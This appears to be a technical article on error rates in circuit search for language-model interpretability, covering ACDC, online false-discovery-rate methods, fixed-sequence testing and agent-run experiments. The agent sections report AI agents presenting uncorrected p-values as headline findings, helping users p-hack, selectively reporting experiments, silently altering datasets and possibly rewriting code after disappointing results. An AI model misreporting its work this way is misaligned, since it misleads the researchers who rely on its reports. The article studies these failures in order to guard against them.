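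The statement "B has a mean effect above 0.04" is thus false in the graph with A and true in the graph without it, and the noise in A's measurement determines which graph the search uses to test the statement.

Conmy and colleagues confirmed in a one-layer toy model that ACDC keeps only one of two interchangeable heads, while a method that ranks heads by gradients found neither. The user also chooses the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues normally tested the heads in a layer from highest-numbered to lowest, but reversed this for the induction task because that order gave better results.

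Reusing the prompts adds a statistical problem. An edge that is idle whether or not A is in the graph will still have a different measured effect in each graph, and each measurement has a 5% chance of being significant. If these chances are independent, a search that always ended up in the graph where the edge looked more significant would have a false positive rate of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. This worst-case rate rises with the number of possible graphs, and ten earlier decisions allow 1,024 of them. ACDC doesn't choose its graph to favour a particular edge, so the real inflation is probably far smaller, but the usual proof that the rate is 5% no longer applies.

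An edge can also become idle after it has passed its test. Suppose τ is 0.01 and the edge from a head to the output has an effect of 0.09, so ACDC keeps it. The head has ten inputs that each account for 0.009 of this effect. If the effects are additive, ACDC then removes all ten, since each is below τ. The head now computes what it would on the corrupted prompt, so removing its edge to the output would change nothing.

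### Confirming the finished circuit on new prompts

The simplest remedy is to run the search on one set of prompts, freeze the circuit it returns, and test that circuit on another set. The list of hypotheses is then fixed before the test prompts are used, so the methods for fixed lists apply again. For each edge, the null hypothesis is that removing it from the finished circuit has a mean effect of at most δ.

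*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes the same division of data for choosing a model's settings. If the two sets are kept apart, it doesn't matter how the search reached its result, so a researcher may try any number of thresholds, metrics and orders on the search prompts.

Confirming a circuit takes little computing time compared with searching for it. The circuit ACDC found for Greater-Than has 68 edges. If each edge has the values from the earlier example (a true effect of 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a δ of 0.05), a single test has 80% power with about 100 prompts. With a Bonferroni correction for 68 edges, each test needs about 260 prompts, so the whole circuit takes about 18,000 patched runs, compared with more than three million for the search. With a Bonferroni correction for all 32,491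 edges, each test would need about 485 prompts.

Setting aside prompts for confirmation weakens the search more when prompts are scarce. Reserving half of them raises the search's standard error by a factor of √2, or 41%, so the search misses more real edges.

Testing edges one at a time can also miss redundant heads. If the finished circuit contains both A and B, each has a mean effect of only 0.04 while the other is in place, so neither is likely to pass a test against a δ of 0.05. But dropping both would lower the logit difference by 2. A researcher who deletes every unconfirmed edge therefore has a new, untested circuit. The researcher can either publish the whole circuit and mark the edges that passed, or test the reduced circuit on a third set of prompts.

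### An error budget for a stream of tests

A search can instead control the FDR as it runs, if it tests every edge on new prompts. The graph is then fixed before the search draws the prompts for the next edge, so each test is valid given all the earlier results. With 100 prompts per edge, ACDC would need 3.2 million prompts for GPT-2 small. It would also need about four passes through the model per prompt instead of one, because it could no longer reuse the clean run, the corrupted run and the run of the current subgraph.

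Statisticians call this setting online testing. Hypotheses arrive one at a time, the tester doesn't need to know how many there will be, and each decision is final. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) describes the usual approach, which relies on a budget called alpha-wealth. Each test uses part of the budget and each discovery restores some of it, so testing can continue indefinitely as long as it keeps producing discoveries.

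Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced the idea in 2008 as alpha-investing. Their method controls the modified FDR, roughly the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015), by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari, then introduced LOND and LORD, the first methods that control the FDR itself.

LORD stands for "levels based on recent discovery". Before the search, the researcher chooses a target α, a starting budget W₀ below α, and a series of shares γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on that add up to at most 1. *e-GAI* (2025) gives the significance level for test t in an improved version, LORD++, as

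α_t = γ_t·W₀ + (α − W₀)·γ_(t−τ₁) + α·(γ_(t−τ₂) + γ_(t−τ₃) + …)

where τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the positions of the earlier discoveries. Each discovery starts a new series of payments, which are largest right afterwards.

The version for e-values is e-LOND, from Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*. Its level depends on the number of discoveries so far, R, and not on when they happened:

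α_t = α·γ_t·(R + 1)

The search keeps a component if its e-value is at least 1/α_t. The table shows both budgets for a target of 10%, a W₀ of 5% and shares of γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), which add up to 1. In this example, tests 1 and 3 lead to discoveries.

| Test | Share γ_t | LORD++ level | e-LOND level | E-value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (discovery) | 1/2 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 20 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 30 |
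| 3 (discovery) | 1/12 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 60 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 5.7% | 1.5% | 67 |
| 5 | 1/30 | 2.1% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 6 | 1/42 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 140 |

LORD++ becomes less strict after a discovery, but e-LOND hardly does. If the next discovery came at test 99, the LORD++ level for test 100 would return to 5%, while e-LOND would require an e-value of about 25,000.

In return, e-LOND needs much weaker assumptions. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) proves that LORD controls the FDR if the test statistics are independent, and *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends this to positive dependence between nearby tests. In a greedy search, the result for one edge changes the hypothesis about the next, so the tests aren't independent even with new prompts. LORD still controls the modified FDR in this case, but these proofs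 don't show that it controls the FDR itself.

The argument for e-LOND takes three steps:

1. Suppose test t leads to a false discovery when there are already R others. The final list has at least R + 1 entries, so this error adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the false discovery proportion.
2. The error requires an e-value of at least 1/α_t, so α_t times the e-value is at least 1. The error therefore adds at most α_t/(R + 1) times the e-value, which equals α·γ_t times the e-value.
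3. An idle component's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so test t adds at most α·γ_t on average. The shares add up to at most 1, so the total is at most α.

Step 3 allows any dependence between e-values, but it fails if we use the same prompts to choose a hypothesis and to test it. For example, an idle edge's e-value might be 0 or 2 with equal probability in each of two graphs. It averages 1 in each graph, but if the two e-values are independent, the larger one averages 1.5.

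Xu and Ramdas compared e-LOND with r-LOND, a p-value method that also allows any dependence but needs a correction like BY's to do so. In simulations with 1,000 hypotheses, e-LOND consistently had more power than r-LOND. It also had more power than a version of LORD that ignores results from dependent tests, once each test depended on roughly the nearest 150 to 250 tests on either side.

A circuit search has an advantage over an endless stream of tests because the number of edges limits the number of tests, so the researcher can give each of the 32,491 edges an equal share, 1/32,491. The first edge then needs an e-value of about 325,000. After 99 discoveries, the requirement falls to about 3,250, the same as e-BH's threshold for a list of 100. If every prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.4, as in the earlier example, the first edge needs 38 prompts and an edge tested after 99 discoveries needs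 25.

The strict early thresholds matter more in a greedy search than in most applications. An edge that fails its test leaves the graph, and every later test runs without it. With too few prompts, the search could return a circuit that has hardly any false edges but doesn't reproduce the behaviour.

### Following the structure of the network

ACDC works from the output towards the input, so one option is to use the network's graph to decide what to test. *DAGGER* (Ramdas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) controls the FDR for hypotheses arranged in a directed acyclic graph, one in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The procedure starts with the hypotheses that have no parents and proceeds level by level. It tests a hypothesis only if it has already rejected all of that hypothesis's parents.

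At each level, it uses a rule similar to BH with a different threshold for each hypothesis:

threshold = α · (ℓ/L) · (m + r + R − 1)/m

L is the number of hypotheses in the graph with nothing below them, ℓ is the number of these at or below the current hypothesis, and m is the number of all hypotheses at or below it. If a hypothesis has several parents, each parent gets an equal fraction of its count. R is the number of discoveries at higher levels, and r is the number at the current level. The procedure finds the largest r for which at least r p-values are within their thresholds.

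For example, suppose late heads X and Y are at the top. Early head Z feeds both, and early head W feeds only X. Then ℓ is 1.5 and m is 2.5 for X, while ℓ is 0.5 and m is 1.5 for Y. With a target of 10% and two discoveries at this level, the thresholds are 0.105 for X and 0.042 for Y, so p-values of 0.01 and 0.03 both pass. Z and W then each get a threshold of at least 0.15. These thresholds are lenient because a false discovery at the end of a list of true ones makes up only a small share of the list.

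If Y's p-value is 0.30 instead, only X passes. W gets a threshold of 0.10, and the search never tests Z, even if Z's entire effect goes through X.

DAGGER is a poor fit for a transformer. A head can affect the output as long as at least one later component that reads it does, but DAGGER would test the head only after selecting all of those components. For a head in the first layer of GPT-2 small, that includes 132 heads in later layers. The requirement suits the gene ontology, a catalogue of biological processes that Ramdas and colleagues used as their main example. A broad process in the catalogue includes all the genes of the narrower ones below it, so if a gene in a narrow process is linked to a disease, every broader process that includes it also contains a linked gene.

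The theorem controls the false discovery rate (FDR) for any graph chosen before the tests, even one that fits badly, provided that the p-values are independent or positively dependent. A version with stricter thresholds allows any dependence. With a badly fitting graph, though, some real components never get tested. Farzaneh and Simeone apply the method to selecting prompt templates for a language model. They build the graph from separate data and another model's predictions of which template is more reliable, and the FDR guarantee holds even if those predictions are wrong.

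A circuit researcher could therefore choose a different graph, such as one that groups the heads by layer. The top hypothesis for a layer is that none of its heads has an effect above δ. It is false whenever one of them does, so the graph's logic always holds. But calculating its p-value from the individual heads' p-values requires patching every head anyway. Patching the whole layer at once would save runs, but heads with opposite effects could cancel out, and the search would then skip a layer that matters.

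Another option is a tree of routes to the output, in which each route's only parent is the same route without its earliest head. This resembles how researchers found the indirect-object circuit by hand, working backwards from a few late heads. Counting only attention heads, GPT-2 small has about 23 trillion such routes, so the tree needs a limit on length. If the limit is two heads, there are 9,504 two-head routes, and their thresholds are about as strict as BH's for that many tests. But the tree saves computing time, because if ten late heads pass, the search has to test at most 1,320 of those routes.

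### Deciding where to spend the next prompt

Even when the hypotheses are fixed, for instance because the search patches each component in the intact network, earlier results can guide which component to test next. Making that choice is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler has to choose which of many machines to play next without knowing their average payouts. In a circuit search, the machines are components, and each play is one patched run on a new prompt.

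*A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021) shows that e-BH's guarantee for e-processes holds no matter how the researcher makes this choice. As before, a component that was skipped on some prompts must not be tested on them later.

A simple rule is ε-greedy selection. Most of the time, the search tests the unselected component with the highest wealth. With a small probability ε, it picks a component at random, so that one with unlucky early results can still be tested again.

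Dropping weak candidates early can avoid many patched runs when most components are idle. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are real and each prompt multiplies a real component's wealth by 1.4. To select all 50 at a target FDR of 10%, e-BH requires each to reach a wealth of 200, which takes 16 prompts. Testing every candidate on 16 prompts takes 16,000 patched runs. Testing them all on four prompts and then continuing with only the 200 wealthiest takes 6,400. The e-BH threshold must still be calculated using all 1,000 candidates. With noisier scores, some real components would be dropped after the first four prompts, which would lower the power but not raise the FDR.

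*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) replaces such rules of thumb with posterior sampling, which tests each component in proportion to how likely it is to be the most promising. Its guarantee on the number of samples assumes that a single sample rarely gives extreme evidence, and also depends on how well the user tunes the method.

Bandit methods don't transfer directly to ACDC. When ACDC removes an edge, the wealth accumulated in the other edges' tests is evidence about the old graph, so their tests for the new graph have to start again with a wealth of 1.

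### How small can the circuit be?

A researcher may care less about individual edges than about finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour. Trying many sizes makes it easier to reach a faithfulness target by luck, as in the earlier examples. Testing the sizes in the right order avoids this problem without a correction for the number of sizes tested.

First, the researcher ranks all edges on one set of prompts. The top 50 edges form one circuit, the top 100 a larger one, and so on, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones. New prompts then show how often each circuit gives the same answer as the full model. For each size, the null hypothesis is that the true rate of agreement is below a target of, say, 85%. Rejecting it certifies the circuit. Farzaneh and Simeone give a p-value for this kind of score, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

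p = exp(−2n · (measured agreement − 0.85)²)

Here n is the number of prompts, and p is 1 if the measured agreement is below the target. The table gives invented results for 500 prompts.

| Edges | Measured agreement | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 97% | 0.0000006 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.00005 |
| 500 | 92% | 0.007 |
| 200 | 90% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 91% | 0.03 |
| 50 | 83% | 1 |

In fixed-sequence testing, the researcher tests circuits from largest to smallest, each at the full 5% level, stops at the first failure and reports the last circuit that passed. In the table, the circuits with 2,000, 1,000 and 500 edges pass and the one with 200 fails, so the researcher reports the 500-edge circuit.

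The family-wise error rate is at most 5%. Testing stops at the first failure, so the procedure can certify a circuit whose true agreement is below 85% only if the first such circuit in the sequence passes. That circuit has at most a 5% chance of passing its test. The bound holds for any number of sizes, even if all the tests use the same prompts and even if agreement doesn't fall steadily as the circuit shrinks.

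Testing circuits from small to large and stopping at the first *pass* gives no such protection. In the table, the 50-edge circuit fails and the 100-edge circuit passes, so the researcher would report 100 edges. Every bad circuit before the first good one has its own chance to pass by luck, as with repeated searches. With ten bad circuits just below the target, the error rate is about 40% if the tests are independent and can reach 50% otherwise. Stopping at the first *failure* in the same order would be valid but useless, because the smallest circuit would normally fail.

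The p-values are valid only because the ranking came from separate prompts.

This procedure is one form of Learn-then-Test, a general method for choosing a trained model's settings so that its error stays below a target. *Learn then Test* (2021) shows that the family-wise error rate of fixed-sequence testing is exactly the chance that the first bad setting passes, so none of the 5% error allowance has to be reserved for later settings. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses fixed-sequence testing to choose how many items to recommend, starting with lists so short that they are certain to meet the target and lengthening them until the first failure. Testing starts at the safest setting, which for circuits is the full network.

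The method's weakness is that one unlucky failure ends the search. In the table, the failure at 200 edges prevents the method from accepting the 100-edge circuit, even though that circuit may be good. *Learn then Test* offers a version with several starting points that share the 5%. With a second start at 100 edges, each start gets 2.5%, and the 100-edge circuit narrowly fails with a p-value of 0.027. The Fallback procedure instead reserves part of the 5% for every size and, after a success, passes that part on to the next size. Hartog and Lei developed a version for e-values, which remains valid under repeated looks at the data.

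Restricting the search to nested circuits also means it might miss the smallest good subset. In the earlier study of all 16,384 subsets of 14 heads, choosing the best measured subset could lead to a false claim 38% of the time. Ranking the heads on separate prompts and then using fixed-sequence testing would keep the error rate at 5%, but the ranking leaves only 14 nested circuits to test.

Farzaneh and Simeone also describe a sequential form, adaptive Learn-then-Test, which replaces each setting's p-value with a betting test. Applied to circuit size, it certifies a circuit once its wealth and that of every larger circuit have reached 20. A false certificate again requires the first bad circuit to pass, and by Ville's inequality the chance that its wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore check after every prompt, publish the smallest circuit certified so far,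 and continue later with new prompts. Certified circuits need no further runs, so each new prompt requires fewer runs as the search moves to smaller sizes.

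## What changes when language-model agents choose the experiments?

ACDC and adaptive Learn-then-Test use earlier results to decide what to test next, but they follow fixed rules that a statistician can analyse. In newer systems, a language-model agent makes this decision. The agent repeatedly writes code or calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step. It can write a hypothesis after seeing the data meant to test it, and it can stop whenever the evidence looks convincing.

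### What current agents test and when they stop

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which looks for features associated with a topic and then writes explanations of them.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) starts from published circuits. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, receives 20 prompts and works out what each component does. In each round it writes three to five hypotheses and chooses experiments, such as patching a component or reading a head's attention pattern. It averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component.

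*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar agent called HyVE. It observes a component, proposes one explanation, designs an intervention to test it, and proposes another if the evidence goes against the first.

| System | What it tests | When it stops | Built-in statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|
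| InterpAgent, feature search | Whether a feature is more active on one group of prompts | After testing every feature | Rank test with BH |
| InterpAgent, explanation loop | Competing explanations of one feature | After a fixed number of rounds, or when the leading explanation stabilises | t-test, used only for ranking |
| Haklay and colleagues' agent | The role of a component in a known circuit | When the agent declares a final hypothesis | None |
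| HyVE | The role of a component in a known circuit | When the agent judges an explanation supported, or after three attempts | None |

Only the feature search has a stopping point that doesn't depend on the results. HyVE's limit of three attempts reduces the risk of accepting a wrong explanation but doesn't eliminate it. If each wrong explanation had a 20% chance of passing validation, an agent that tried up to three independent wrong ones would accept one 49% of the time. Khan and colleagues don't report how often wrong explanations actually pass. When no explanation passes, HyVE keeps the last one and marks it as tentative.

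### Which of InterpAgent's error rates survive

InterpAgent's feature search compares a feature's activations on one group of prompts, such as Spanish sentences, with its activations on all other prompts. It uses the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which depends only on the order of the values, and applies BH across features. If the groups are fixed beforehand and the tests meet BH's conditions, BH controls the FDR of each group's list at the stated level.

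However, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe the groups both as labels supplied with the prompts and as clusters that the program forms from the activations. Clustering would use the same data to form the groups and to test them. Suppose a feature's activations on 100 prompts are noise. If we put the 50 highest in one group and the 50 lowest in the other, the rank test gives a z-score of 8.6. Clustering on thousands of features at once also makes the p-values too small, though the effect on any single feature is much weaker.

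The search then removes features with small effects, and a language model screens the rest, leaving 0.2% to 4.0% of the initial candidates. If BH returned 1,000 features with an FDR of 5%, about 50 would be false on average, and if a filter kept 20 features, all 20 could be false. A filter for large effects probably removes more false features than true ones, but BH's guarantee no longer covers the final list. With e-BH, the researcher could have checked whether the remaining e-values still met the threshold for the shorter list.

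The explanation loop has no error rate to preserve. According to the main text, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. The program then scores the explanation on seven metrics, including the p-value from a t-test on the activations. The appendix instead defines the first group as prompts on which the feature's activation exceeds a threshold. Under that definition, the test compares high activations with low ones, so the p-value will usually be small however bad the explanation is.

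Even under the definition in the main text, the loop can score five explanations. If all five were wrong and their p-values were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 5% in 23% of cases.

Choosing among five candidates also affects the paper's main result. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared an initial explanation of each feature with up to four refined ones. A refined explanation ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if all five explanations were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time, so these figures are weak evidence that refinement helps.

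InterpAgent also studies features rather than circuits. A feature can be active on Spanish text without contributing to the model's Spanish output. InterpAgent can change a feature's activation and observe the effect, but this step is optional and by default doesn't influence the ranking. The p-values are for associations between features and prompts, so they can't show that a feature belongs to a circuit.

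### How an agent can be right without evidence

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six circuits from earlier papers and had GPT-5 judge whether its explanations matched the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with human researchers, but it did about as well as a simpler system in which the same model received a fixed batch of results and could not run its own experiments.

One possible reason is that Claude already knew some of the answers. When the team asked it about the indirect-object circuit, it listed the individual heads and their roles from memory. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms. For other circuits, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

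To find out how much the experiments mattered, the team mixed the results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy on the indirect-object task barely fell until the shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially, so the agent did use its results. At lower levels, the agent may have relied on memory or recovered the pattern despite the noise.

The published answers can also be wrong. One head in Pythia-160M was labeled a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one, but the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 ordinary text samples. An agent that repeats the published label would score better than one that reports the 42% result.

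Khan and colleagues reduced the risk of recall by using 84 small transformers whose 163 components have known roles. Researchers had trained these networks to follow simple programs, such as one that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". With the best model for each measure, HyVE chose the correct role from five categories for 79% of components and correctly described the whole task for 83% of circuits.

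An agent can describe a circuit correctly without testing the description. On 31 of the circuits, the team compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same underlying model. Both described the task correctly about 77% of the time, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Removing HyVE's validation step lowered its accuracy on whole tasks by only 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

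Skipping causal tests is riskier when the examples alone don't show what a component does. In a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, some components carry information about the sum but have little effect on the output. HyVE described eight of the ten components correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro it got one right and seven wrong, mostly because it mistook signals that correlated with the sum for causes.

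### Many attempts and one report

An agent can also run far more analyses than a person would. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured the consequences with simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on anything. Each of 100 datasets contained 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, measured at two times. The team asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". The share of datasets for which the agent reported a p-value of at most 5% was:

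- 54% for Claude Opus 5.5;
- 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5;
- 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol;
- 98% for GPT-6-Luna.

These were economic data, but a circuit search gives an agent similar choices of metric, corruption, prompts and components.

Three of the four agents corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple tests, with a median of 312 to 378 tests. However, the p-value they returned as the main finding was always uncorrected, so a reader who saw only that value would not know about the other tests. The corrected value appeared at the start of only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings.

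Users can push an agent in the same direction. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes real sessions in which users asked an agent to find any seven-day period with a significant result, or a reason to exclude an inconvenient date, and the agent sometimes helped. The company now audits completed sessions for such requests and for experiments that someone extended after seeing the results.

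Running more analyses does not always bias the answer. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports on 20 runs each of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, using data on immigration and support for welfare. Claude Code tried nearly three times as many model specifications as Codex, but both agents' estimates stayed close to the consensus of human analysts. The verdicts the agents drew from those estimates were more vulnerable to bias than the estimates themselves.

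Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two programs that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Both chose which experiments to report by their test scores, even when the training or validation results were weak. In a circuit search, this would be like choosing among candidate circuits by their faithfulness on the prompts set aside for confirmation. The programs also sometimes created their own datasets, or used only part of the ones provided, without mentioning it in the paper.

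### What a complete log can correct

One advantage of an agent's work over a person's is that software can save every command, result and abandoned attempt, a record people rarely keep. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological flaws in the generated papers. The model correctly judged whether a flaw was present 51% of the time from the paper alone and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

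A Bonferroni correction that counts only the tests in the log can be too weak. Suppose an agent prints the average effects of 144 idle heads and runs one significance test, on the head with the largest effect. The log contains a single test, but if the heads' measurements are independent, its p-value will be below 5% more than 99.9% of the time. The correction has to cover every head the agent might have tested if the data had looked different.

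The count also depends on when the agent stops. Suppose it runs independent tests of idle heads one by one, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests so far, and stops when the result is below 5%. The thresholds for the first three tests are then 5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. With up to ten tests, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. Dividing the 5% among the tests before the search starts would keep that chance at or below 5%.

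Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-Sol data from a 1994 study of minimum wages and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. The model counted 26 specifications, and correcting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In 200 runs on versions of the data with a randomly reassigned treatment, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252. Correcting for the specifications listed in one run can make a real finding statistically insignificant, even when the list is too short to guarantee an error rate.

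A log may also be incomplete. GPT models return only summaries of their reasoning, so an agent can compare analyses without leaving a full record. If a researcher rewrites the instructions after a disappointing run, the log of the final run doesn't include the earlier runs. The record has to cover the whole project, including failed code and abandoned sessions. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible for human review.

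### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose measuring the agent's selection directly, which is possible because an agent can start again with no memory of its first run. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one analysis with a p-value of u.
2. A program draws many smaller random subsets of the data and runs the agent's saved analysis on each. It separates the subsets with a p-value of at most u from the rest.
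3. Fresh copies of the agent analyse subsets from both groups, using the original instructions. Let a₁ be the share that choose the same analysis when its p-value is at most u, and a₀ the share that do so when it is higher.
4. The corrected p-value is

p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

If the results don't influence the agent's choice, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays at u. In the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again in 12.6% of the favourable subsets (a₁) and 7.2% of the others (a₀), which raised the p-value from 0.025 (u) to 0.043.

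On the simulated trials, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. It also reduced power. When the programme had a real effect that a test planned in advance would detect 79% of the time, the corrected test detected an effect 49% of the time.

The method works only if the agent makes the same choice often enough to measure. In the trials with no effect, 19 of 99 analyses never recurred in 640 replays. A claim about a whole circuit of 26 heads might almost never recur exactly, so the method would work better for a claim about one head. Even then, 640 replays of an agent that makes 14 tool calls per component would take about 9,000 calls. Adding replays until the corrected p-value is significant would be optional stopping again.

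Economists may need this method because they can't easily collect a new dataset, but circuit researchers can often generate new prompts with little effort and test the agent's claim on those, as they would for a circuit found by any other search.

### POPPER's sequential tests

Another option is to control the error rate while the agent works. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, which tests a broad hypothesis through a series of narrower ones. If the broad hypothesis is that a gene regulates an immune protein, a narrower one might be that the two are active in the same tissues.

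In each round, one agent designs a test, and a language model checks whether it is relevant to the main hypothesis. A second agent then runs the test and returns a p-value, which the program converts to an e-value:

e = κ·p^(κ − 1)

κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher fixes beforehand. The result is a valid e-value as long as the p-value is valid. The program multiplies the e-values from successive rounds and accepts the main hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α. The product is an e-process, so the program can check it after each round.

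With κ = 1/2, the formula becomes 1/(2√p). In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the first test had a p-value of 1, which gave an e-value of 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which gave an e-value of 5.3 and raised the product to 2.67. The paper lists no p-value for the third test, but the final product implies that this test halved the running product. The fourth test had a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the product to 30.8, above the threshold of 10 for an error rate of 10%. The conversion is demanding, because a single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reach that threshold.

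Huang and colleagues measured the false positive rate, which had a target of 10%, by shuffling columns in their datasets to remove any real relationship. One of their three sets of hypotheses, DiscoveryBench, covers six fields, including sociology and economics. The other two concern the immune proteins interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma.

| Version | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
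|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Fisher's test instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| No relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% | 78.0% | not reported |

POPPER's power was between 58% and 64%. Fisher's method combines a fixed number of independent p-values and does not protect against stopping early. The results in the last two rows have a different cause. Those versions used the same e-values as POPPER, but weaker reasoning or irrelevant tests violated the assumptions behind the e-values.

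These rates apply to one hypothesis at a time. For multiple hypotheses, Huang and colleagues suggest applying e-BH to the final e-values, but they did not test this.

### What would have to hold for circuits

POPPER's guarantee requires that whenever the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every narrower test is also true. Suppose the main null hypothesis is that patching a head has a mean effect of at most δ. An agent might test whether the head attends to names more than to other words. A head can do this without affecting the output, so the test could produce strong evidence for a false claim. Huang and colleagues found this kind of error in 17% of 128 failed runs. Their relevance checker rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied by the main hypothesis, while human raters gave 77% that rating.

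Patching tests can violate the same requirement if the agent chooses the sentence template. A head whose mean effect over all templates is below δ may have an effect above δ on some of them, and the agent could look for those. The researcher could change the main null hypothesis to "the effect is at most δ on every template". The agent could then choose templates freely, but rejecting this hypothesis would show only that the head's effect is above δ on at least one template.

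Each p-value must also be valid given everything the agent has already seen. POPPER's design agent sees the names of tables and columns but not the data in them. The agent that runs the test does see the data and chooses a statistical method to suit them. If it ran two independent tests in each round and reported only the smaller p-value, the expected e-value under the null hypothesis would be 4/3 instead of 1, with κ = 1/2. Over five rounds, the expected product of the e-values could reach 4.2, which would raise the guaranteed bound on the false-positive rate from 10% to 42%.

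In circuit search, the agent should write the complete test before a separate program draws new prompts at random. Haklay and colleagues' agent writes many of its own prompts. These are useful for exploring an idea, but they aren't a random sample from any population, so they can't be used to calculate a valid p-value for a population's mean effect.

Any chain of e-values has to include every completed test. POPPER retries experiments that fail and leaves them out if they never succeed. This is harmless when the failure has nothing to do with the result, but an agent could also treat a disappointing result as a mistake and rewrite the code. It would have many opportunities to do so, because errors are common. In HyVE, only 52% of GPT-5.4's code runs finished without one. A program that records each p-value before the agent sees it would prevent the agent from replacing results this way.

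Finally, Huang and colleagues assume that the agents' training is independent of the test data. An agent that remembers the indirect-object circuit can still run a valid test on newly drawn prompts, because knowing which heads to test doesn't change how an idle head behaves on them. But if the agent's training data included results for a published set of prompts, testing on those prompts would reuse the evidence that suggested the hypothesis.

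## How could a pipeline report an error rate and show that it is right?

New prompts, tests written in advance and a complete log make an agent's claims easier to trust, and the same practices work for a fixed algorithm or a person. A pipeline that follows them can state an error rate for its circuits and support it with a mathematical guarantee, a measurement, or both.

A pipeline can support its error rate with a proof or a measurement. If the prompts are independent draws, the scores stay within their limits and the program sets each bet before reading the score, e-BH provably keeps the FDR at or below its target on any network. The proof no longer applies if an assumption fails or the code has a bug. To measure the rate, the researcher runs the pipeline many times on cases where the right answer is known and counts the errors. The measured rate includes the effects of bugs and broken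 assumptions, but it describes only the networks and settings tested.

An FDR of 10% is an average over many runs, not the probability that a particular published circuit is wrong. If a pipeline returns a fully correct circuit in 80 of 100 searches and a circuit with half its components wrong in the other 20, its FDR is 10%.

Searches that return nothing also affect the average, because each one counts as zero. If no head has an effect above the threshold, a pipeline with an FDR of 10% returns something in one search out of ten, and everything it returns is false. If a researcher publishes only that search, the circuit is completely false even though the reported error rate is correct, so readers also need to know about the searches that returned nothing.

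### A protocol

1. **Declare the claim.** Before drawing any test prompts, the researcher writes down the population of prompts, the corruption, the score and its limits, the state of the rest of the network, and the smallest effect of interest, δ. They also choose the target FDR and the stopping rule.
2. **Log every hypothesis.** The pipeline records each component and setting before testing it, and keeps the record if it later abandons the test.
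3. **Keep an e-process for each hypothesis.** Every component still in the search runs on each new prompt before anyone decides whether to continue.
4. **Select the components.** When the search stops, e-BH turns the e-values into a list with the stated FDR.
5. **Confirm the circuit.** The researcher freezes the circuit and tests it on further prompts, removing one component at a time.
6. **Report the whole search.** The report gives the stopping rule, the point at which the search stopped, and any searches that failed.

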